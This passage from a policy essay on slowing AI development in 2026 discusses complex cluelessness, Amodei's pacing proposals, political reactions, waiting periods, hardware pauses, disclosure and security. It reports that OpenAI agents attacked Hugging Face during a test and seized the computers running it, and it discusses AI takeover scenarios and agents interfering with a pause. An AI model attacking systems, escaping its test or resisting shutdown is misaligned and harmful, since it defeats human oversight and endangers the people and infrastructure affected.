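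The long-run effect of slowing AI seems to be a case of complex cluelessness. A slowdown gives researchers time to make AI safer, but it also gives rivals time to catch up and empowers whoever enforces it. Suppose a one-year slowdown reduces the chance of losing control of AI by between 1 and 5 percentage points, and increases the chance of domination by a rival state by between 0 and 6 points. If both outcomes are equally bad, the slowdown could be anywhere from 5 points better to 5 points worse than not slowing down.

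That can change if companies first secure their models against theft. If this reduced the extra risk from a rival to between 0 and 1 point, the slowdown would be neutral at worst and 5 points better at best. Someone who had no idea how to weigh the original arguments would then have a reason to slow down, or at least no reason not to. Complex cluelessness about one policy is therefore compatible with clear advice about another. Greaves herself calls for urgent preparation in a paper with Chan and colleagues.

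### The dispute over pacing

The public debate in 2026 was mainly about caution versus the drawbacks of delay. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July, and Amodei took up the phrase in his September essay. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet through a lasting network of hijacked computers.

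Amodei proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies coordinate their safety standards and pace, and that governments seek agreements with authoritarian states. He didn't propose halting training. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that he prefers checkpoints, where a model that reaches a given level of capability can't advance until its developer demonstrates certain safety properties. The length of any delay then depends on what the developer has learned, as it should if the reason for waiting is option value.

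President Trump rejected the idea within days. He spoke of "negative forces" predicting things that he said wouldn't happen (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). He also said that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*) and that all the country needed was a smart president (CBS News, 2026, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) identifies competition with China as his main reason and notes that his allies called the warnings overblown or self-serving.

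Ignorance doesn't support the claim that the predicted harms won't happen, because that claim is itself a forecast, and a more confident one than most of those in the simulations. The objection about China is much stronger, because it identifies a permanent loss that delay might cause. Assessing it requires knowing how far ahead American companies are and how much a slowdown would reduce that lead. Amodei puts the lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

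The administration did accept some oversight, drawing up a voluntary accord with six technology companies in September. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). Two weeks earlier, though, Trump had told an Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" of AI (Business Standard, *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*).

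Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the American government's main AI agency and a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, made a stark case for caution in his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November. He said there was a high risk of AI taking over within three years, and that the odds would be roughly even if companies built AI as fast as they could. He also said that he had no quantitative model for this and no class of similar events to count. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to such estimates therefore applies in full, and a government couldn't justify a costly restriction by citing his estimate alone.

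Christiano's argument about timing is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on the coin flip. He thinks companies should slow down now so that they can slow down later, when it matters more. Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes his worry that if a company built very powerful AI and delayed releasing it, somebody might well steal the system or the methods behind it. In Patel's interview, *Paul Christiano* (2026), he calls for a pause in algorithmic progress until companies can protect both. But he also pointed to the dangers of not using AI while other companies and nations do, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026).

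In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei calls a complete pause infeasible and undesirable but asks Congress for legislation that includes risk assessments, independent testing and a speed limit on self-improvement. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successor. It adds that Anthropic had already adopted a 14-day wait, postponed its next big training run by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 staff to safety and alignment work.

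A waiting period is an unusual rule because it sets a minimum time between generations, whatever the value of r. A 90-day wait would allow about four generations a year, even if training took no time. If each generation doubled the quality of the software, quality would improve 16-fold in a year. A 14-day wait would allow 26 generations and a 67-million-fold improvement. But a 90-day wait wouldn't prevent a large jump within a single generation, or stop models that had already completed the wait from improving the software around them.

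The proposal drew criticism from both sides. Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video company, objected that Amodei discussed aligning AI at length but not aligning the officials who would hold a kill switch over it, Freedom Bunker reports. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi complained that the proposed risk reports and audits might lack enforcement, and said Amodei should state whether he would want a pause if every country joined it.

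In October, more than two dozen researchers suggested that factories stop making chips that can train new frontier models and instead make chips that can only run existing ones. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes this as a pause of perhaps ten years. A pause built into hardware would be hard to evade, but also hard to reverse if it turned out to be a mistake. The AI 2027 author Daniel Kokotajlo has proposed a slowdown, called Plan A, intended to keep development reversible. Even under this plan, the economy would roughly double every year and only 8 per cent of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026).

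### Measures that more than one argument supports

The November 2026 elections made it more likely that the United States will pass an AI law, but not that the law will be strong. Wiblin counts at least 250 Democrats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so a bill that Trump opposes needs many Republican votes. Measures that appeal only to people who expect an intelligence explosion are unlikely to win that much support.

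Disclosure has the broadest support. Those who favour caution want it as an early warning, and those who would rather wait need it for evidence, because most of the relevant data are inside the companies. It also helps with complex cluelessness by showing which of the competing arguments is stronger. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend incident reporting too, and Wiblin sees signs that incident reporting and whistleblower protection could win very large majorities in Congress.

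McCandlish objects that disclosure would help other developers go faster, but this applies less to confidential reports to a government. Zvi worries that a company could satisfy the law with a harmless report and keep the important one for itself. Someone who shares Sacks's fear of regulatory capture will expect reporting requirements to grow into a system of permits.

Tested means of pausing AI development are useful to anyone who isn't sure whether to pause. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, uses the term "capability restraint" in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) for the ability to steer and restrain AI development when safety requires it. A society can have that ability without using it. In the option-value example, going ahead immediately was the better choice once the government could easily undo a loss of control. So people who want fast development have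 a reason to want reliable ways to stop it, and a government that can stop it quickly can wait longer for evidence before doing so.

The tests matter because a written plan may fail in practice. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments, AI companies and data-centre operators develop ways to pause particular research workloads, and that countries run war games of an intelligence explosion. A drill might show that it takes three weeks to find out which machines are running the automated research, that nobody has the authority to switch them off at a weekend, or that the agents can interfere. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face ended up in control of the computers running their own test.

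Le Pogam's objection to the officials who hold the kill switch applies even if the switch works perfectly. Chan and colleagues admit that a government could misuse badly designed powers by slowing every company except a favoured one. A narrow power with a published trigger and court review would reduce that danger but slow the response. Even when a mechanism exists, people may not dare to use it. Rodriguez points out that every week a company holds back, its rivals can win over customers and staff. In its 2025 safety framework, OpenAI says it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

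People who otherwise disagree about China support securing models against theft. Wiblin thinks Congress could require companies to fix their security before they train more powerful models, and says nobody there likes the prospect of Chinese theft. Christiano thinks security makes a later slowdown possible. People who oppose any slowdown can still support security as a way to protect the American lead.

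But better security can conflict with outside scrutiny. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised embedded evaluators employee-level access, but Zvi reports that they haven't fully delivered it, partly to protect their intellectual property. Each evaluator with full access is another person who could leak information, and a company can always cite that risk as a reason to limit access.
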